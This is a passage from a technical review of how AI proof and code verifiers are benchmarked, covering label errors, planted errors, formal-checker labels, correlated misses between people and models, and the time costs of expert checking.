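This is only an illustration, but the last row shows how serious the problem could be. With a correlation of 0.5, a perfect verifier would match about 89% of the labels, less than GPT-5's 90.8%. To reach its score, GPT-5 would have to repeat the judges' mistakes on at least 1.6% of the proofs. A perfect verifier would tie with GPT-5 at a correlation of about 0.43.

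Label errors on this scale matter when researchers compare the best verifiers with each other or with people, but they can't explain why GPT-4.1 matched only 61% of the labels.

The calculation also assumes that judges are as likely to reject a sound proof as to pass a flawed one. If they mostly err by overlooking things, the effect is lopsided. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If a share θ of the proofs is sound, and judges pass a share s of the sound proofs and a share f of the flawed ones, they will mark as correct

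sθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the judges pass 98% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones. They passed 43% of the Open Proof Corpus, so the true share of sound proofs would be (0.43 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10), or 37.5%. A perfect verifier would then reject about 15% of the proofs labeled correct, and researchers would count each rejection as a false alarm. Correcting for this requires independent estimates of the two pass rates, which require better labels than the existing ones.

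Whether a model looks better or worse than a person can also depend on who supplies the labels. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and the model GPT-5.6 Sol each marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in traces written by AI agents. The two people agreed with each other on 86.8% of these decisions. The model therefore looks worse than a second person when scored against the first annotator's labels (84.5% agreement) and better when scored against the second's (91.5%).

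If all three figures cover the same decisions, they also show how often each rater disagreed with both of the others. The first annotator did so on 10.1% of decisions, the model on 5.4% and the second annotator on 3.1%. The rater who disagreed may still have been right, but a study that used only the first annotator would have given the model a misleadingly low score.

### Majority labels in ProcessBench

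Having several experts label each solution reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave every ProcessBench solution to three experts, who each identified the first wrong step or marked the solution correct. If the three did not all agree, up to two more experts labeled it until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

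Zheng and colleagues tested only models, but a rough human score can be calculated from their agreement figures. When three of five experts agree, for example, three votes match the final label and two don't. Adding up the votes separately for flawed and correct solutions gives the share that matched the label in each group, and the usual F1 formula combines the two shares. The last column gives the F1 of OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model in the original tests.

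| Source of problems | First three experts unanimous on flawed solutions | Votes matching the label, flawed | Votes matching the label, correct | Implied human F1 | o1-mini F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 87% | 98% | 92 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 59.4% | 84% | 96% | 90 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 81% | 93% | 87 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 79% | 92% | 85 | 82.4 |

By this estimate, a model from 2024 matched the labels about as often as a single expert. The estimate favors the experts, because each expert's vote helped set the label and the experts could read the reference solutions, while the model saw only the problem and the trace.

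Scores in the high 80s on ProcessBench may therefore be a poor guide to which verifier is better. Results with newer models also suggest this. *LeanPRM* reports average F1 scores of 84.5 to 84.9 for three Claude models from 2026 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all below o1-mini's 87.9. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if these models were worse than o1-mini at checking short solutions. The newer models may be objecting to things that the experts accepted or missed.

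When most experts would miss an error, a majority vote is less accurate than one expert's label. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of overlooking a subtle flaw, and those who notice it all name the same step. If three of five must agree on an error, the vote labels the solution correct 68% of the time. These are also the solutions where a good verifier would be most useful.

Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes hard cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the mix of problems, though they add that the discarded solutions may have been beyond their annotators' abilities. They also say some error locations may still be wrong, especially on olympiad-level problems.

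There appears to be no published correction of the labels in ProcessBench or PRM800K, the large human-labeled set described earlier. Some researchers who reuse PRM800K have instead dropped items they distrust. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes scoring steps in three categories and removing steps that passed all three but had been marked incorrect by a person. This makes the set more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the person or the category scores were wrong.

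### Labels that favor particular verifiers

A verifier has an advantage on a test if it was trained on labels like those used to score it. *LeanPRM* gives unusually clear evidence of this. The researchers trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on PRM800K's human labels and another on labels made with the Lean proof assistant. The table compares both with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger commercial model with no special training for the task. Each row uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

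| Test | Source of the labels | Small model, PRM800K labels | Small model, Lean labels | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | experts | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Hard2Verify | experts | 63.1 | 72.8 | 85.5 |
| IMO-GradingBench | experts | 57.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 |
| LeanPRM-Bench | Lean and a language model | 60.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

The small model trained on PRM800K beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench but trailed it by 22 and 26 points on the other two tests with expert labels. The small model trained on Lean labels matched GPT-5.6 Sol on LeanPRM-Bench, whose labels came from the same procedure as the model's training data. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 13 points on Hard2Verify and 17 points on IMO-GradingBench.

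Human labeling by itself can't explain the first result, since people also labeled Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. *LeanPRM* points to the similarity between the solutions in PRM800K and ProcessBench, and to how the two datasets treat missing reasons. The same caution applies to OPC-R1-8B, which was trained on the Open Proof Corpus judges' own verdicts.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses human labels twice in its evaluation. It first checks its automatic labels against PRM800K's human labels, then tests the resulting PRM on ProcessBench, which is also human-labeled. Good results at both stages are evidence that the method reproduces expert judgment on this kind of mathematics. But if the experts in both projects tended to overlook the same kinds of error, neither stage would reveal the problem.

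#### Issue summaries in the Open Proof Corpus

A model can also influence how humans label solutions. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges o4-mini's summary of possible problems in each proof. They instructed o4-mini not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at spotting errors.

The researchers concluded that the summaries introduced no bias, because o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' about as often after the change as before. This test makes a large shift toward o4-mini's opinions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out all bias.

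A small shift in o4-mini's agreement with the judges could have gone unnoticed. If 500 proofs came before the change and o4-mini matched the judges on about 84% of them, a rise of up to three points could be due to chance. The researchers also added more problems from international competitions as models did well on national ones. Harder problems could have lowered agreement while the summaries raised it. Even without any bias, some rise would be expected if o4-mini's warnings were often correct and the judges acted on them.

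The test also doesn't cover errors missing from a summary. A judge who has worked through o4-mini's list may look less carefully for other errors. If the judge and o4-mini both miss an error, the judge labels the proof correct, and their agreement goes up. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have given a clearer answer. Dekoninck and colleagues withheld them in the experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, to avoid compounding any bias.

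*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relied on models much more heavily. It covers reasoning about audio recordings, not mathematics, but others could use the same procedure for proofs. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, first labeled every step. People then reviewed all the traces on which the models disagreed, but only a sample of 200 of those on which the models agreed completely. An error that both models missed would usually stay in the benchmark labeled as a correct step. Zhao and colleagues report that the two people who reviewed the sample agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, but this figure doesn't measure how often they overruled the models.

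### Planted errors

Researchers can use planted errors to show that a verifier outperforms people, as they did for CriticGPT, because nobody has to find the errors to label them. But the CriticGPT study also showed that planted errors are artificial and that the way researchers select them can favor either the verifier or the people.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, planted errors in solutions that PRM800K's labelers had marked as entirely correct. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to include specific kinds of error, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases. Five volunteers checked a tenth of them and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, up to about 500 cases could have a faulty label.

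Song and colleagues also measured human performance, which few benchmarks of this kind do. People scored 83.8, and the best model, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. The reference labels came from the procedure that planted the errors, not from a person's reading of the trace, so people could lose points as verifiers do. The 16 points they lost include both errors they overlooked and labels that were wrong, and the share of each can't be determined from the score.

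Benchmarks with planted errors still depend partly on human judgment. Any mistake that PRM800K's labelers overlooked in an original solution remains in the PRMBench version, where it counts as a correct step. Researchers also decide what counts as an error. Two of PRMBench's nine categories test whether a checker flags redundant or circular reasoning, even though a redundant step can be true.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that errors inserted by heuristics or language models are unnatural. The results described earlier support this view, since GPT-4o was much better at classifying steps in traces with planted errors than in traces with natural ones. A verifier's score on planted errors is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how it would do on a model's own mistakes.

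### Labels from formal checkers

A formal checker applies fixed rules, so fatigue and oversight don't affect its results. Kamoi and colleagues labeled steps with two such checkers: Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

In one example, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A model's first step concludes B from A and "A implies B". Its second step concludes C from B and "A implies B". For each step, Z3 searches for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for the first step, so that step is valid. The second step is invalid because B can be true while C is false. C does follow from the original premises, but the step used "A implies B" where it needed "B implies C".

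Kamoi and colleagues used formal verification to label 40,000 solution steps and trained process reward models (PRMs) on them. They then tested the PRMs against the experts' labels in ProcessBench, measuring how often a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training raised this from 75.9% to 85.8% for a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B. The improvement is good evidence that the experts' labels reflect whether steps are actually correct, because training only on formal labels made the model agree with the experts more often.

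The labels apply to proofs that a model wrote in formal language, so the method never has to translate a finished English solution. Half of the steps come from logic puzzles that were already formal. The other half come from English math word problems, with the conditions rewritten as formal premises and a candidate answer as the statement to prove. Kamoi and colleagues kept the word problems to about grade-school level to simplify checking.

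#### Lean labels for ordinary proofs

*LeanPRM* describes a way to label proofs written in ordinary language. A model writes each step in both English and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean then checks the formal version. If a step fails, a second model decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the Lean code, and may repair the code once. The first step with a mathematical fault and every later step count as wrong. If Lean accepts the whole proof, the second model checks that the English matches the Lean version.

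The researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit the results without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled flawed. It then examined individual flagged steps, grouped by the kind of fault the second model had recorded. Where the recorded fault concerned the Lean code, such as a theorem in the wrong form, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs with this kind of recorded fault.

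In each of the two largest remaining groups, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, the auditor still judged 13 of the 30 sampled steps to be sound. *LeanPRM* attributes this mostly to correct steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons. On this evidence, the procedure is much better at certifying a correct proof than at locating an error in a flawed one. The audit also relied on a single Claude model to judge proofs written by other Claude models.

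A label can fit the Lean code better than the English, as with one proof in LeanPRM-Bench. The theorem concerns 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25, and the proof relies on finding pairs whose product is a perfect square. Each number has one of 512 patterns of odd and even exponents in its prime factorization, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. According to step 5, n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs. While more than 512 numbers remain, two must share a pattern, so we can remove that pair and repeat the argument with the other n − 2.

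The reference label marks step 5 as the first error, on the ground that the argument doesn't justify the count. But the count seems right. The remaining n − 2 numbers give at least (n − 514)/2 pairs, and adding the pair already set aside gives (n − 512)/2.

The Lean version of step 5 identifies each pair by the square root of its product, so two pairs with the same product would count only once, and the argument no longer guarantees the total. The English proof doesn't count pairs this way until step 6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both first objected at step 6, and the benchmark marked them wrong. Judged from the English text alone, their answer looks at least as good as the label.

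Four commercial models all mislabeled the same 26 of the benchmark's 200 proofs. Some of these cases depend on conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops before its conclusion. *LeanPRM* also reports that the number of flags a verifier placed before the expert-labeled step on ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379 as its training progressed. The researchers suspect a difference in convention and say that an audit of those early flags would settle the question. Such an audit would also show whether some of the flags were real errors that the experts missed.

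### Tests on code

Tests give programs a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code, but a person or a model still has to write the tests. Suppose a task says to round to the nearest whole number, and a test expects 2.5 to become 3. A program that uses Python's built-in `round` fails because `round(2.5)` returns 2. A checker that approved the program would be marked wrong because the task was ambiguous. When tests cover too few cases, a checker can also be marked wrong for reporting a real bug.

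Test results also apply to the whole program, so researchers who want labels for single steps must infer them. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, the study of software tests described earlier, people corrected about one in ten of the inferred step labels.

### Reviewing the disagreements

The most direct way to answer the circularity argument is to have experts recheck the cases where a verifier and a label disagree. Two studies outside mathematics give some idea of what the experts would find.

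*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compared a model's labels with human labels on 200 factual claims. A second review of the 37 disagreements corrected seven of the human labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which models tended to agree on an answer other than the published one. An automated check marked the published answer wrong for 238 questions and right for 653. People reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

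In both studies, the label was wrong in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the disputes, and the model was wrong more often than the label. GPT-5 disagreed with the judges on about 27 of the 292 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus test. If a similar share of the labels on the disputed proofs were wrong, its accuracy would rise to about 93%. Proofs may well differ from the factual claims and cybersecurity questions in the two studies, but reviewing the 27 or so disputed proofs would show how many of their labels are wrong.

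If researchers review only the traces on which a verifier and the human labels disagree, the verifier's score can hardly fall. Each label they overturn is likely to gain the verifier a point, while mistakes it shares with the labelers are never reviewed. Researchers can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the traces on which the two agree, but this fails if the reviewers make the same mistakes. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, reports that its automated labels matched a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims, but notes that this can't rule out a bias that the models share with the labeling guidelines.

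It also matters who settles disputes over labels. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists and other annotators marked the first error in traces containing real model mistakes. The researchers decided 42 of the 237 labels, and 16 of 24 in a smaller set they treated as critical. There may have been no one better qualified available, but the researchers' own judgment has the most influence on the cases that matter most to their findings.

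In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), the researchers fix the verifier's prompts, settings and outputs before they look at any human label, so they can't adjust the verifier to fit the labels. They sample proofs from different levels of agreement and record each proof's chance of selection so that they can estimate results for the full set. A second annotator labels 180 of the proofs without seeing the first annotator's verdicts. When both annotators reject a proof, the researchers record how often the two name exactly the same first error and how often their answers are within one step of each other. These rates give a human baseline for locating errors in the same proofs that the verifier checked.

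## Whether people and machines miss the same errors

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *Error correlation* is how much more often two checkers are wrong on the same items than they would be by chance. Neither their separate accuracy scores nor how often they agree is enough on its own to determine it.

### Error correlation, agreement and kappa

Suppose a person and a verifier each miss 20% of the errors in a set of traces. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4% of the errors. If the correlation between their misses is r, the formula used earlier for two judges gives the share both miss as 0.04 + r × 0.2 × 0.8.

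| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | Share of the person's misses that the verifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Three times as many errors get past both checkers when the correlation between their misses is 0.5 as when it is zero, even though each checker's own accuracy is the same in both cases.

Raw agreement does not measure whether two checkers miss the same errors, because they agree both when they are right and when they make the same mistake. In the invented example below, each pair of checkers judges 200 traces, half of them flawed. Each checker makes as many mistakes on flawed traces as on sound ones.

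| | Checkers A and B | Checkers C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Traces each one misjudges | 10 | 40 |
| Traces both misjudge | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement on verdicts | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa on verdicts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error correlation | −0.05 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Every checker here calls half the traces flawed, so two of them would agree on 50% by chance. Both pairs agree on 90% of traces, which gives each a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The kappas are equal even though B shares none of A's mistakes and D repeats three quarters of C's.

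*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced *error consistency* to compare people and image-recognition models. It is kappa computed on whether each checker was right or wrong on each item, and it equals r when the two checkers have the same error rate. When the rates differ, neither measure can reach 1. If a verifier misses 10% of errors and a person misses the same ones plus another 20% of all errors, the person catches nothing the verifier missed, yet the correlation is only 0.51 and the error consistency 0.41.

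A positive correlation also doesn't prove that two checkers share a particular weakness, because it can arise just from some errors being harder than others. Suppose a person and a verifier both catch every error in the easier half, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each then misses 20% of all errors, both miss the same 8%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.25. Replacing the verifier with an equally good one might not reduce that 8%.

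### Errors that models share

Most of the evidence on shared errors compares models with other models, and little of it concerns mathematics or code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

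This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Its baseline also assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Question writers often include a plausible wrong option that would attract independent test-takers too, so part of the excess probably comes from the questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlation directly. Their judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared the choices with reference labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

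n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which for ten judges gives about 3.5. This describes how much independent information ten votes contain about a judge's average error rate. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%), so the added independence didn't make up for the small models' weaker judgments.

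Mistakes in the labels could explain some of the high correlation among strong judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each err independently on 4% of the items. The judges would appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, because their correct answers on the mislabeled items would be counted as shared errors. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label mistakes barely affect the correlation among their weaker judges, but acknowledge that systematic ones could distort it. The same problem affects any study that finds stronger models making more similar errors against fixed labels.

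Verifiers with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models that explain their verdicts with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. The two kinds of judge resemble a critic and a process reward model, but they judged chemistry answers, essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas about 50% would have matched if their errors had been independent.

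In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, critics caught about half of the planted bugs on which a classifier was most confidently wrong. Part of the difference may come from how each study determined what counted as an error. Rao and Callison-Burch scored their judges against human ratings, which may follow conventions that no model was told about, whereas the planted bugs were known to be errors.

For code, *PROBE* (2026) compares a second model's findings with GPT-5.6 Luna's on bugs that maintainers had fixed. The second model found 87% of the bugs that Luna found in all nine attempts but 5% of those Luna never found, so it was little help with the bugs Luna missed. If the two models' findings had been unrelated within each category of bug, the second model's rate would have been 12% to 17% however often Luna found the bug.

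#### Checking one's own work

A writer and a checker can also make correlated errors. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. The averages below come from the accuracy that Dekoninck and colleagues report for each pairing of writer and judge.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
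|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

Overall, the models correctly judged 80.5% of their own proofs and 84.4% of the others'. Each model counts equally as writer and as judge in both averages, so the gap can't come from one model being a poor judge or another writing confusing proofs. The most likely explanation is that whatever caused a model's error when it wrote a proof also caused it to miss the error when it checked the proof. Favoritism toward its own style would also explain the gap. The gap averages about four points and is reversed for Qwen, so checking with a different model doesn't guarantee catching the error.

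Repeated checks by several strong models can also miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. A verification tool called OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. Since it did so with an older model, the checking procedure evidently mattered as well as the model. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how often OSVerify misses errors that the other models catch.

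### People and models on the same work

Fewer studies compare the errors of people with those of models, and most of them record agreement or types of comment rather than which errors both miss.

#### Mathematics

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied grading in a proof-based undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded 30 students' answers to a five-part problem using the same marking scheme. The two assistants gave the same rating for solution quality 87% of the time. The model matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time and the undergraduate 63% of the time. On the last part, the assistants agreed on 93% of answers, while the model agreed with each assistant on only a third.

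Agreement between the model and the assistants was low, but much of their disagreement was about how severely to grade mistakes. The model had often found the same mistake as the assistant and graded it more harshly. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. The assistants often disagreed with each other because one of them had overlooked a mistake. The comparison could not reveal mistakes that all three graders overlooked.

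*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports the opposite bias on university-level proofs. Model judges often identified a fatal flaw but gave generous partial credit, while human graders penalized it heavily. A model can therefore see the same error as a person and give a much lower or much higher grade. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), the best models' grades correlated with human grades at least as well as two people's grades did with each other, but that could happen whether the models missed the same errors as people or different ones.

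*GTBench* (2026) compares the kinds of failure that human experts and a model judge reported in graph theory proofs. For the same answers in one topic, the experts most often reported hallucinated claims, while the judge most often reported the wrong choice of algorithm. The benchmark's developers suspect that the judge struggles to notice subtle errors in definitions. On connectivity problems, the experts reported two kinds of failure about equally often, and the judge reported only one of them. These comparisons use totals, so they don't show which errors each person or model missed.

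*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) provides the clearest evidence in mathematics that people miss errors that models catch. Its method has a model review a proof several times and rejects the proof if any review finds an error. The researchers examined proofs in IMO-GradingBench that their verifier had rejected but human annotators had labeled correct. For GPT-5-mini and stronger models, most of these rejections were based on real, critical errors that the annotators had missed. However, the researchers were judging their own verifier, and they concentrated on disagreements, so their analysis did not capture errors that both the annotators and the model missed.

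#### Code

The CRBugBench results described earlier allow a rough estimate for code. All five agents in the earlier table did worse on the bugs that reviewers had missed, as they would if agents and reviewers found the same bugs difficult. For those agents, the estimated correlation between human and machine misses is 0.17 to 0.24.

The estimated correlation is similar to that among Hossain and colleagues' small judges and well below that among their strongest ones. But the estimate depends on the benchmark's equal split between bugs that reviewers caught and bugs they missed, and on the two halves being otherwise comparable. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that reviewers, users and agents all miss, so the true correlation is probably higher.

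*PROBE* suggests a wider separation. It compared how well one run of GPT-5.6 Luna covered the findings of another run and the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Across 28 types of bug, the median run covered the other run's findings 6.3 times as well as it covered the fixed bugs. This doesn't show that people overlooked what the agent reported, because maintainers may have noticed a problem and decided not to fix it, and the agent may repeat the same false alarm in every run.

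In *ELABORATION* (2025), five graduate students in computer science and GPT-4 Turbo debugged solutions to competitive programming problems, and the students tended to identify different types of error than the model did. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the difference in types doesn't show how many individual bugs both missed.

#### Other kinds of text

Researchers have measured the overlap between people and models more precisely outside mathematics and code. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had people and models mark the exact words containing errors in machine translations and in short texts generated from data, and the words using propaganda techniques in news articles. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the model marks they judged correct overlapped with human marks on only 24% of characters, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match.

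Part of that gap comes from where each annotator began and ended a mark, but much of it must come from errors that people didn't mark. People weren't clearly more reliable than the models. The researchers judged 45% of a sample of human marks fully correct, compared with about half of a sample of the models' marks, although the two samples didn't cover the same tasks. At least on these tasks, the models and the crowdworkers made mistakes at similar rates but in largely different places.

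*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of the instruction files, mostly prose, that developers write for coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI tool reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the tool had missed. Nearly a quarter of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI tools' comments, while the AI tools commented far more on formatting. Missing cases and unjustified steps are also common errors in proofs, so automated verifiers might overlook those too.

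### Why misses might coincide or differ

Fluent writing can mislead both people and machines. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), two or three referees checked each AI-written solution to a set of research problems. They repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". A person or machine checking such a proof line by line finds mostly correct lines, and the gap comes where the missing argument is hardest to supply.

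Training could also teach verifiers to miss the errors that people miss. A process reward model that learns from human labels will tend to accept the kinds of steps that labelers wrongly accepted, and a critic trained on ratings will tend to raise the objections that raters recognize. No study appears to have measured whether either effect leads people and verifiers to miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that a short round of training on preference data slightly reduced the error correlation among small models, by 0.02, but they did not compare the models with people. Some shared errors may not depend on such training. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday reasoning problems in which changing a single word made both people and models more or less accurate.

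People also miss errors for reasons that don't apply to software, such as getting tired, running out of time or deciding that some material isn't worth opening. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists who assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals remarked that AI reviewers read the papers' code, which human reviewers would not have done. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. Authors and reviewers had missed these mistakes, and the paper attributes such oversights largely to deadlines.

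Verifiers don't get tired, but they report errors in sound steps, and they do worse when there is more to read, as the agents on CRBugBench did with large changes. These false reports can make the overall correlation between human and verifier mistakes misleading, because they make a verifier's mistakes look different from a person's without helping it catch anything the person missed. To measure shared misses, researchers should therefore calculate the correlation on flawed traces only.

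If people miss errors mostly through inattention and models mostly through inability, their misses should overlap least on calculation slips, since a model's checking doesn't lapse through fatigue, and most on subtle gaps in difficult arguments. The studies described here don't sort errors finely enough to test this.

### Measuring shared misses

To count the errors that a person and a verifier both miss, researchers need a list of errors that comes from neither of them. Human reference labels don't work for this because they leave out any errors the labelers overlooked.

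The errors that a person and a verifier find aren't enough to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method would work here if the checkers' misses were independent. Suppose there are 100 errors, and a person and a verifier each find 80. With independent misses, about 64 errors would be on both lists, and the estimated total would be 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. With a correlation of 0.5, the lists would share 72 errors, and the estimate would be 89. Together the checkers would have found 88 errors, so about one would seem to remain when there were actually 12.

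Additional reviews can be misleading when reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose half of a set of proofs are flawed, and each reviewer passes 90% of the sound proofs and 30% of the flawed ones. A proof that passes one review has a 75% chance of being sound. If reviewers err independently, passing three reviews raises this to 96%. If they all pass the same proofs, the chance stays at 75% however many people or models review them.

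Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyze this problem for labels from people and AI systems that may share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. They show that a method that assumes independent judgments can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. They also show that, under some conditions, further reviews of an existing label can't distinguish a correct label from one caused by a shared bias, while asking for a new label can. Their experiments used simulated data, factual claims and health questions. For mathematics, their result suggests having someone assess a proof afresh instead of asking whether an earlier verdict seems right.

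Planted errors come closest to an error list that is independent of the checkers. McAleese and colleagues and Ospanov and colleagues each tested people and models on the same planted errors, but they mainly report separate scores for the two groups. In either data set, counting the errors that both groups missed would directly measure how correlated their misses are. McAleese and colleagues' bugs would be less suitable for this, because the selection favored bugs that had fooled a critic model, so the list depends partly on one of the checkers.

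Corrected research papers are another possible source of known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests verifiers on papers with errors that their authors later corrected, and a verifier gets credit for naming the corrected result or a place inside it. Like the bugs that developers later fixed, these errors come from normal work and not from either checker, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

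Blind double labeling doesn't catch errors that both annotators confidently overlook. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* sets out a protocol in which a third expert settles only the cases that two annotators judge differently or find unclear.

A correlation between a person and a verifier also means little without the correlation between two people for comparison. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual shapes, had ten people judge the same images. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The strongest models scored 0.54 to 0.59 against the group, within the range of individual people. A comparable study of proofs or code would need several qualified people for each trace, each seeing the traces in a different random order. Otherwise, as *Beyond accuracy* points out, people will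 make mistakes on the same items only because they tire toward the end of a session.

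## Time and cost of checking

Expert checking is slow, so it is rarely practical to have several qualified people check every trace. Participants in the word-problem study by Zhou and colleagues needed about a minute per solution, but a program or an olympiad proof can take an hour or more. The published times cover different kinds of work, so an average of them would mean little.

### What the human figures include

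Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT study took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique from scratch, not counting the separate job of rating critiques. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because a task was broken or not in English, so they didn't keep the median low by skipping hard programs. The average could be higher if a few reviews took very long.

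The largest time per trace comes from Hard2Verify, which took over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions. Pandit and colleagues report that a solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and that the longest took up to four hours. The averages add up to 153 minutes per solution, or 510 hours in total, so the 63 minutes must cover all three rounds of review. With about nine steps per solution, the work comes to roughly 16 minutes per step, or 10 minutes without the reviews. Annotators labeled every step, which is more than a checker has to do to reach a verdict or find the first error. The total probably leaves out the researchers' own time on the pilot study and spot checks.

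Dekoninck and colleagues do not report how many hours judges spent grading the Open Proof Corpus, but thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, so there were about 5,570 gradings. If all thirteen judges had worked forty-hour weeks, each grading would have taken an average of about 22 minutes. The true figure is probably lower, since the judges graded very different numbers of proofs and are unlikely to have all worked full time.

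The researchers designed the project for speed because they thought judges couldn't reasonably spend hours on each problem. Judges only had to give a verdict and a short reason, and many of the problems were easier than those in Hard2Verify. The gap between 22 and 153 minutes therefore comes at least as much from the amount of labeling and review as from how fast people read proofs.

### What a verifier costs to run

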